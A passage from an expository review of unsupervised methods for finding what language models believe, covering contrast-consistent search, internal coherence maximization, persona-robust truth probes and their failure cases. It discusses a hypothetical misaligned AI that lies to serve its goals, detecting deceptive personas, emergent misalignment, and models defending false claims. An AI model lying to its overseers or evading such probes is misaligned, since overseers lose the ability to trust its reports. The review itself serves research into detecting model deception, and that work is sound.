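Alice's evasions resemble a case that worried Burns more. A model with superhuman knowledge might represent what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it works for, and it could know as much as the model and lie whenever that served its goals. The 50/50 test would not exclude this AI's answers, because they would be confident even on hard questions.

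Burns's suggestion relies on a liar having to keep track of its lies. Suppose a search has reduced the candidates to two, the model's belief and the simulated AI's answers, and we don't know which is which. We can still find every question on which they disagree, and those are the questions on which the simulated AI lies. If it lies deliberately, its part of the computation should contain a signal that it is lying. We could then train a separate probe on each candidate's representations to predict where the two disagree, without knowing the correct answer to any question. The representations that predict disagreement better should belong to the simulated AI.

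This use of disagreement is ingenious, but it requires separating the simulated AI's representations from the model's own, and both are in the same activations. The signal may also not be specific to the liar. Alice answers wrongly exactly when a text is about a company, so any representation that includes the topic can predict her wrong answers, whether or not it belongs to a liar. The topic would similarly predict the lies of a misaligned AI that lied mainly about its own plans. To be useful, the test would have to compare questions the AI lies about with questions on the same topic that it doesn't lie about.

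The test also detects only personas that lie. It would miss a simulated flat-earther, or a near copy of the model that is mistaken about one thing, because both are sincere and have no lie to be aware of. Burns offered the idea only as a rough sketch for one situation, and he assumed that the simulated AI would not know about the test.

### Is there a belief behind the personas?

We have so far assumed that the model has a belief of its own alongside those of its characters, but some researchers describe language models in ways that cast doubt on this. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play explains the behavior of chatbots better than human-like mental states do. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarizes the more recent Persona Selection Model, according to which a chatbot's behavior comes from selecting and refining an assistant persona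 out of the many that the language model learned from its training text.

In the extreme version of this view, a model is nothing but its simulations. The existence claim would then be false, and a consistency search could find only the beliefs of some character. Joshi and colleagues (2024), whose work the same paper describes, argue that models learn from their training data to group truthful personas with each other and untruthful personas with each other. If so, even a direction that tracks truth well might represent what truthful authors tend to write rather than what the model believes.

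The extreme view seems too strong. A model that can play both an astronomer and a flat-earther presumably uses much of the same information for both roles, and some of it may be accurate information that the flat-earther would deny. But a probe for belief requires a verdict on each sentence, and the shared information need not take that form.

A practical alternative is to count the default assistant's view as the model's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the position that its assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discarded the questions where the answer didn't agree with the facts. This makes the idea testable, but the definition relies on what the assistant says. For questions that people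 can't check, we don't know whether the assistant has an incentive to lie or has merely learned to say what people find convincing.

The assistant at least seems to have an identifiable place in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and used PCA to find the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as consultant and reviewer to roles such as bard and ghost. The default assistant was near the consultant end of this direction and closer to the middle of the others. The researchers repeated the analysis on a version of one model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and found nearly the same directions.

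Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to adopt other identities. The activations also moved away from that end without being pushed, particularly when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own processes. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona.

Their axis could be useful alongside a truth probe because it gives some indication of which persona is active, though not of which statements that persona accepts. The assistant also may not be the best-informed character the model can simulate, and a feature that tracks the assistant's beliefs could turn out to be the human simulator.

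### Truth probes under role-play

If a model has beliefs of its own, a probe for them should give the same answers whichever character the model plays. Several experiments from 2026 tested this by training a truth probe in one setting and applying it in another. They show whether there is a stable signal for a consistency search to find, but they don't test such searches directly, because all the probes were trained with labels.

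*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each one, the researchers wrote false statements the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same subjects that the persona would have rejected. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and checked whether its scores changed when Llama 3.3 70B took on each persona.

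With a detailed prompt, the model claimed the persona's identity every time, but its internal scores changed little. Falsehoods the persona would have believed kept slightly higher scores than those it would have rejected, but they still didn't score like true statements. A separate probe could distinguish the two kinds of falsehood, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This suggests that the model represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true. That separation helps anyone trying to identify belief by consistency, but the persona's signal may be another candidate for belief.

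Training can have a larger effect than a prompt. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1, training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character and on the character's self-descriptions, raised them by about 0.12. The largest change was in a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In that model, the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

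The models' behavior also changed. When challenged on a false claim they had just made, the lightly trained models defended it 14% of the time, the thoroughly trained ones 62%, and the malicious one 56%. If training changes the internal signal and the behavior together, the model may no longer believe the truth. In that case the persona's belief is becoming the model's own, and any method has less and less difference between them to detect.

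The researchers acknowledge that the probe in these experiments may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The statements also appeared in the user's message, so the model hadn't produced them. Von Klinski and colleagues addressed the second problem with 8,916 answers that three models wrote. For each of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each model answered about 100 questions twice, once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant.

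Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested could distinguish the assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table shows, for Llama 3.3 70B, the probability that a probe scores a true answer higher than a false one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score false answers higher.

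| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
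| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe, with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two columns help to explain the failures. In the persona-belief test, the prompt assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not express it. A probe that followed the character's beliefs would score near 0. None of the probes in the table scored that low, though the character clearly affected some of them. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. All of the earlier probes in the table scored below chance on this test, most of them far below. So these probes seem to have tracked whether an answer obeyed the instructions more than whether it matched the character's beliefs.

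That helped the researchers build a better probe. It learned from ordinary true and false statements, along with examples where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In these examples, the true answer goes against the prompt and is very unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without the shared persona prompt. This is the best evidence so far that a model keeps something close to the assistant's belief while it plays someone who disagrees.

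It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to find that belief without labels. The new probe works because people labeled the true answers in the examples where the model was told to answer incorrectly. A search that uses only consistency has no comparable basis for choosing the assistant's answers over the flat-earther's. The test did not include CCS.

### When the signal itself reverses

The evidence from longer conversations is less reassuring. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity. They began with a short exchange in which a user announces "opposite day" and the model starts reversing its answers. The probe's scores reversed too, so it rated wrong answers as factual.

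The probe may only have learned what the model considers the appropriate reply. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues added orders to answer wrongly. They then replayed two conversations that involved other models. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

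Scores for unrelated facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. But scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed, so answers the probe had first placed on the factual side moved to the other side. The scores also reversed when the model wrote its own half of the conversation about consciousness. A science-fiction story that the prompt presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit a model that takes on a role suggested by the conversation, and the story's weak effect suggests that reading about a character is not enough to make the model take on that role.

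These findings are hard to reconcile with the new probe's success, especially since both studies included Gemma 3 27B. The conversations may influence the model more than a one-line persona prompt does, and von Klinski and colleagues say they didn't test long conversations. The questions also differ. Nobody can verify whether a model is conscious, although the claims about chakras are less ambiguous. The two teams also read the activations at different tokens. Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would be an obvious first step in distinguishing these explanations.

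A consistency check could easily miss such a reversal. The reversal resembles the question-by-question flip in the second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, except that here the model's activations change and the probe stays the same. Checking the probe against unrelated facts wouldn't reveal the change either, because the probe's scores for those facts hardly move.

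## Does it help to require that answers predict one another?

The rules of logic don't connect the answers to unrelated questions, which is why so many labelings satisfy them. But a language model's prediction of one answer depends on the other answers it has seen, even when the questions are unrelated. After ten correct answers, it predicts that the eleventh will be correct, and after ten answers by a flat-earther, it predicts another that a flat-earther would give. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that obey a few logical rules and that the model can also predict from one another.

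ICM starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It uses only the probabilities this model assigns to the words "True" and "False", not probes or activations, so it can find only what a suitable prompt could get the model to output.

### How ICM labels a dataset

Each item xᵢ is a claim, such as a proposed answer to a question, and its label yᵢ is "True" or "False". ICM gives a set D of labeled items the score

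U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, ICM hides one label at a time, puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled items).

The sum is 0 if the model predicts every label with certainty, and it becomes more negative as the predictions get worse. Random labels score badly because the visible labels don't help the model predict the hidden one. This excludes nearly all of the 10³⁰ consistent labelings of 100 independent sentences, since very few follow any pattern a model could recognize.

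However, marking every claim "True" would make the labels perfectly predictable. I(D) penalizes this solution by counting the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The researchers used very simple rules for contradiction: two different answers to a question can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers started with α = 50. At that value, an improvement of 0.04 in the total log-probability is enough to outweigh a contradictory pair, which the sum counts twice. So it's not surprising that maximizing the score left many contradictions in the labels, which the researchers added a step to repair.

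There are far too many labelings to try them all, so ICM searches as follows:

1. Choose a few items, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another item, preferably one with a logical connection to an item that already has a label. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations of the two and keep the one with the best score.
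4. Accept the result if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls from 10 as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to items that already have labels.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape a poor start. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth. In a test with 128 items, the search took between two and four steps per item on average. The finished labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the model.

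### When predictability decides

The researchers illustrate the score with four claims about what is harmless:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. That leaves four consistent labelings, one for each way of labeling claims 2 and 4. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims 2 and 4 both being true, 0.2 to both being false, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. If claim 4 is true, claim 2 is true with probability 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. The table gives the other conditional probabilities and the mutual predictability of just these two labels.

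| Claim 2 | Claim 4 | Probability of claim 2's label given claim 4's | Probability of claim 4's label given claim 2's | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.31 |
| false | false | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.81 |
| true | false | 0.33 | 0.14 | −3.04 |
| false | true | 0.14 | 0.33 | −3.04 |

Logic doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, but the first clearly does better on predictability. The mixed labelings do badly because no single idea of harmlessness explains both labels.

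The first row also scores higher than the second, which is the true/false swap that CCS can't detect. ICM has an advantage here because the model already understands the words "True" and "False". Logical rules sometimes help too. If a question comes with three wrong answers, the swap breaks a rule by marking three different answers true. In one experiment, the researchers started the search with only wrong labels, and accuracy fell only moderately.

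A rival that follows its own pattern is harder to exclude. Suppose the model distinguishes two kinds of labeler, accurate ones and flat-earthers, and initially assigns 90% probability to an accurate one. Given the kind of labeler, it assigns 95% probability to the label that kind would give. Each flat-earther label on a claim where the two kinds disagree then multiplies the odds in favor of a flat-earther by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two such labels change the odds from 9 to 1 against to about 40 to 1 in favor.

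In a large dataset, the visible labels therefore show the model which labeler produced them before it predicts the hidden label. The flat-earther's labels and the accurate ones both score about log 0.95 per claim, so the model's initial expectation of an accurate labeler has almost no effect on the score.

If the model could predict the flat-earther's labels with 97% probability, those labels would score higher than the accurate ones. The same could happen with the human simulator's labels on questions where people have a firm opinion and the truth is hard to work out. The search could still arrive at the accurate labels, because its first few guesses depend on which labeler the model treats as most likely, and later labels tend to follow the early ones. But then the outcome would depend on salience again, as it did for CCS.

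### Results on real tasks

The researchers tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models with three main tasks. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two. They labeled between 2,048 and 2,560 training items per task. The table gives accuracy on separate test items.

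| Method | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS probe, best layer | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Training on crowdworkers' labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Training on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |

ICM scores within about a point of training on correct labels and far above CCS. The researchers thought this was suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments with files that contained no labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models may have seen some of the test questions in their pretraining text, although their accuracy without any examples was only about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA.

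The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to beliefs. A model that labeled claims the way a typical misinformed person does should do badly on TruthfulQA, so ICM apparently didn't find that person's opinions. ICM could still have found the opinions of a well-informed person, who would also get these questions right.

Another experiment compared ICM's labels with correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's mistakes agree with the model's own understanding of the task. If they're right, the result is good evidence that ICM finds a concept the model really has, but further checks of predictability are unlikely to expose the mistakes.

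Logical consistency contributes surprisingly little. Removing the consistency rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The rule was crucial on Alpaca, because without it the search nearly always gave every item the same label. The researchers conclude that the rule mainly prevents such collapses and that mutual predictability accounts for most of the success.

The elaborate search may not be essential either. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods that share some of its ingredients in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one of these methods, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels the items, then repeatedly relabels them, using some of its own labels as examples. According to Canavan and colleagues, this produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

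### An assistant trained without human labels

The ICM researchers also trained a chatbot from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 5,000 pairs of responses and used ICM to label which response in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The responses were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant that splits the data into parts and labels each part with a model trained on the rest. They trained a reward model on these labels to score responses, then trained the chatbot by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. They trained a second chatbot in the same way, but with a reward model trained on high-quality human labels.

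A reward model built for commercial use with Claude 4 Opus judged the results. On average, the two chatbots did equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. In a direct comparison of the reward models, ICM's version for Claude 4 Sonnet was 79% accurate with 5,000 training pairs, somewhat below the human-trained version. On the two hardest test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the human-trained one reached 66%.

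These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels, but they concern what people want from an assistant. People have written a great deal about helpfulness and honesty, and the instruction specified which concepts to use. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ICM can recover a belief that people don't share or couldn't check.

The same problem affects the use of ICM on moral questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to three benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* to find out whether base models can reason morally without being taught. Base models are trained on the writing of both utilitarians and Kantians, and the judgments of either group could be consistent and highly predictable. So if the search returned one set of judgments, that wouldn't show that the model held them.

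### When something else is more salient

The ICM researchers designed one task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built a dataset of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the word "sun". They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. They conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't already salient to the model.

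The sun example is a little unfair, since no method could discover a private preference without being told about it. It is more worrying when the prompt names the right concept and the method finds another. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't run ICM, but they included bootstrapped few-shot prompting as an alternative that needs less compute, along with CCS and PCA. Their easy-to-hard baseline was a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

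In their first test, the model saw a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge which was right. The researchers then added a distraction that favored a randomly chosen solution.

| Distraction | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | stays within 5 points |
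| One solution is in the past or future tense | stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowered accuracy the most because agreement with a person is the most salient of the three features. This fits the earlier results with Alice. But a professor's answer is also evidence, unlike punctuation. A small model that can't solve the problem might reasonably come to believe the professor, and then even a method that tracked its beliefs perfectly would lose accuracy.

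The second test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly gave the political labels, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles described below still agreed more with the political labels.

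The third test used comments from news sites, some toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the answers from almost every method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which had failed the political test.

The easy-to-hard probe failed on political statements. It was trained only on comparisons of numbers, so it can't have picked up politics from its training data. Perhaps a model of this size can't check most political claims and partly judges them by their politics. The probe would then be reading the model's opinion correctly, but the opinion would be wrong. Accuracy scores can't distinguish this from a probe that has found the wrong feature.

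### Ensembles and mixed methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they combined easy labels with an unsupervised search by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the ordinary loss on the number comparisons. They hoped the search would find features that matter in the difficult data, while the labels would exclude features unrelated to truth.

The other remedy combines many probes, on the theory that at least one will have found the truth even if the most salient one hasn't. The researchers took either 128 or 256 probes, which were random directions or the leading directions found by PCA, and weighted them in one of two ways:

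- Under consensus weighting, each new probe is added as it stands if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the items, and with its answers reversed if it doesn't.
- Under easy-to-hard weighting, a probe has more influence if it does well on the number comparisons. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a true claim above a false one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at 0.5, which is chance.

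The ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that didn't favor political leaning over factual correctness. They didn't repeat this success with the news comments, and neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. The weakness of consensus is that probes that all respond to the same salient feature will agree with each other. Weighting by easy examples avoids this only if a probe for the rival feature gives wrong answers on those examples. A probe for toxicity might fail on comparisons of numbers, since these are never toxic, but a probe for what an educated person would say would get them all right.

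All these tests also gave the unsupervised probes some help. The researchers used labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and they read the activations at the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems.

### Removing the distraction first

Another approach is to remove salient distracting features before the search begins. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, do this by changing how CCS normalizes the activations. The problem is the product h·a of a distracting feature h and the answer a, which ordinary normalization leaves in place when h is balanced. Averaging the two texts in a contrast pair cancels every term that depends on a and keeps the term that depends only on h, so the average can reveal the distracting feature without revealing which answer is right.

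The method sorts the pairs into clusters by these averages, so that h should be the same throughout each cluster. It then normalizes each cluster separately, which removes h·a but preserves truth as long as both right answers occur within the cluster.

Laurito and colleagues repeated several of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, mainly on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Both distraction rows in the table involve film reviews.

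| Distraction | Search | Ordinary normalization (%) | Cluster normalization (%) | Probe trained on labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word after each text | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word after each text | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The repair clearly works for random words. For Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but hardly affects PCA. Some of the original problems were also milder in these replications. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, though most of the probes didn't find the reviews' sentiment either. In the experiment where an anti-capitalist Alice gives wrong answers about companies, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original failure on any of three models. CCS was accurate even without the repair, which further weakens the evidence from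 that experiment.

Cluster normalization assumes, as its developers acknowledge, that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. This seems doubtful in the review task, because the right answer depends on whether the review is favorable, and the model probably represents that before it reads either "positive" or "negative". The pairs could then fall into a favorable cluster and an unfavorable one, and normalization would remove the truth along with everything else constant within each cluster. The good results suggest that the clusters mostly reflected the distractions instead. In other datasets, nobody could tell which had happened without checking labels.

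Canavan and colleagues tried the method on math problems with the professor's answer and found that it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that "a professor said the answer is 12" doesn't sort problems into obvious groups, because whether the professor agrees with the first solution depends on the numbers in each problem.

Laurito and colleagues say that their method, cluster normalization, doesn't separate what a model knows from what it simulates. To show this, they tested Mistral-7B on claims that invite common misconceptions. Instructions to interpret each claim literally and avoid myths raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 73%, and attributing the answers to a Professor Smith raised it to 76%. With cluster normalization, the figures were almost the same, at 65%, 74% and 76%.

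### One-sided data and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution was correct, but when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data. This surprised the researchers because, in theory, normalization should remove truth from any completely one-sided dataset, including both of these.

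A possible explanation is that normalization depends on what the model represents, not on the real labels. Llama 3.1 8B may classify most correct solutions as correct, but also many incorrect ones. Its verdicts would then vary even when all the solutions are wrong, and normalization would not remove that variation. If so, the model's own verdicts need to be balanced, which is even harder to arrange without labels than a balance of correct and incorrect solutions.

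One-sided data should be a problem for mutual predictability too. If 99% of the claims are true, marking them all true is nearly correct and makes the labels extremely predictable, so the score does little to help identify the false ones. A consistency rule helps only if the dataset contains claims that contradict each other.

In a last test, on Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give the math very high or low scores and the politics intermediate ones. The researchers measured relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the math scores. It is 50% if both kinds of claim get the same distribution of scores and close to 100% if only the math gets extreme scores.

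No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. When the two kinds of claim have the same average score, 60% corresponds to math scores spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. This also counts against the 50/50 test, which relies on a probe being less confident when it reads the views of someone who has no answer.

### Coherence as a short description

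Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a whole set of answers as

χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

If the model's probabilities are coherent, this is the logarithm of the probability it gives the whole set. An efficient compression code based on the model needs about −χ bits to write the answers down, so maximizing coherence means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description. Statisticians have long preferred short descriptions as a form of regularization, which discourages a learner from fitting accidental patterns in its data.

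ICM's score is closely related, but the model predicts each answer from *all* the others, not just the earlier ones. Unlike that score, the probability of the whole set retains the model's initial expectation, so the accurate labels start with an advantage of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, over the flat-earther's. But that advantage doesn't grow with the dataset. If the model predicts the flat-earther's labels with 97% probability and the accurate ones with 95%, the flat-earther's labels gain 0.03 bits per claim and overtake the accurate ones after slightly more than 100 claims.

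The most coherent answers may not be the ones the model finds most probable individually. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, someone chooses a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and four other combinations have 0.175 each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, although mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3) and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. If a belief is the answer a model considers most probable on a given question, maximizing coherence can select answers the model doesn't believe.

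### What the theory guarantees

The theory's first guarantee concerns a set of answers for which some correct labels are available. Suppose people have labeled N questions, chosen at random from all the questions of interest. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the answers on all the questions differs from their accuracy on the labeled ones by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

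For answers that take 50 bits to describe, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 23 percentage points. With 10,000 labels it is about 7 points. Shorter descriptions make the margin smaller, so accuracy on the labeled questions is a better guide to accuracy on the rest. But two sets of answers with equally short descriptions get the same margin, so choosing between them requires the labels. The guarantee also requires a random sample of labeled questions, which nobody can draw from questions that people can't check.

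Qiu and colleagues say that the supervision comes from the model's original training. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that depends on the prior, the probabilities that determine which descriptions count as short. The bound is highest when the prior is closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They recommend using a pretrained language model as the prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of data.

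They caution that the theorem applies to the worst cases, and that the regularizer with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate in practice. They haven't compared it with other regularizers experimentally. Another problem is that a pretrained model approximates the process that generates *text*. This is close to the process that generates correct answers where people write mostly correct things, but where people are systematically wrong, the closest match to the text is a human simulator, and the theorem gives no reason to expect anything better.

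One objection is that coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the training text contradicts most such theories, which makes them less coherent from the start. This works only if the correct answers have a shorter description than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, the search may settle on coherent but false answers. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available information picks out a *unique* best set, even with a good prior.

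Their experiments give some support to the optimistic side. A model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised each of its answers to 100 GSM8K questions in light of the others, and its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced math problems and, when told to, incorrect but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probabilities more than deceptive ones did, so the comparison exposed errors that the judge couldn't have found directly.

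Qiu and colleagues go too far in equating plausibility across many related contexts with truthfulness. GPT-5 was instructed to be convincing, and nothing in their description suggests that it also had to make its errors fit together. A persona with a systematic view of the world would produce errors that fit together, so each would be easier to predict from the rest.

Their own experiment with personas illustrates the risk. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model rewrote its answers in light of its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers admit to choosing the clearest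 of three setups, and they measured style, not accuracy. Still, the search for mutual predictability led to the emotional style even though only four of the 16 questions were emotional.

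## What if the model's own beliefs are inconsistent?

A consistency search assumes that the model's own beliefs pass the consistency test. The rivals in the earlier sections might pass equally well, but they could also be more consistent than the model's beliefs. People often hold conflicting beliefs, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. If a model's beliefs are like this, the existence claim fails in the form that CCS needs. The model still has beliefs, but a search for the most consistent feature may select a rival instead.

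### A belief that loses to an irrelevant feature

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the "Yes" text of a contrast pair and 0.4 to the "No" text. An irrelevant feature, such as the first word of the question, gives 0.95 and 0.05.

| Feature | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's belief | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| First word | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

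The irrelevant feature's loss is 1/80 of the belief's. The belief does no better than a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, even though the belief's averaged prediction, ½(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7, is on the correct side of 0.5. The symmetric version of the loss lowers the belief's loss to 0.08, which is still 32 times the irrelevant feature's.

A trained probe can repair this case. Because 0.8 and 0.4 lie on opposite sides of 0.5, multiplying the probe's weights by ten turns them into almost 1 and about 0.02. Larger weights don't help with a pair like 0.8 and 0.6, where the model accepts both a statement and its negation. Normalization helps there if the model leans toward "true" by the same amount on every question, since it subtracts the common lean. So inconsistency remains a serious problem only if the model accepts or rejects both halves of many pairs, and if this varies from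 question to question. If the model did this on 10% of questions, a probe with its outputs scaled all the way to 0 or 1 would have an average loss of at least 0.1, compared with almost nothing for the first word.

The model's own beliefs are inconsistent at least on compound questions, but an idealized persona's might not be. The near copy of the model in an earlier section can't be much more coherent than the model, because its coherence comes from the model. A dogmatic persona can be. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, note that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome, such as every stock price rising by exactly 150%, is coherent whatever events one asks about. A model that simulates such a character doesn't have to balance uncertain evidence, and the CCS loss rewards certainty as well as consistency.

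### How coherent are stated probabilities?

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how often models break the negation rule. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 of the items, the labels were that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked separately whether each label applies and whether it does not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they compared the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word with probabilities it writes out.

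| Source of the probabilities | Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

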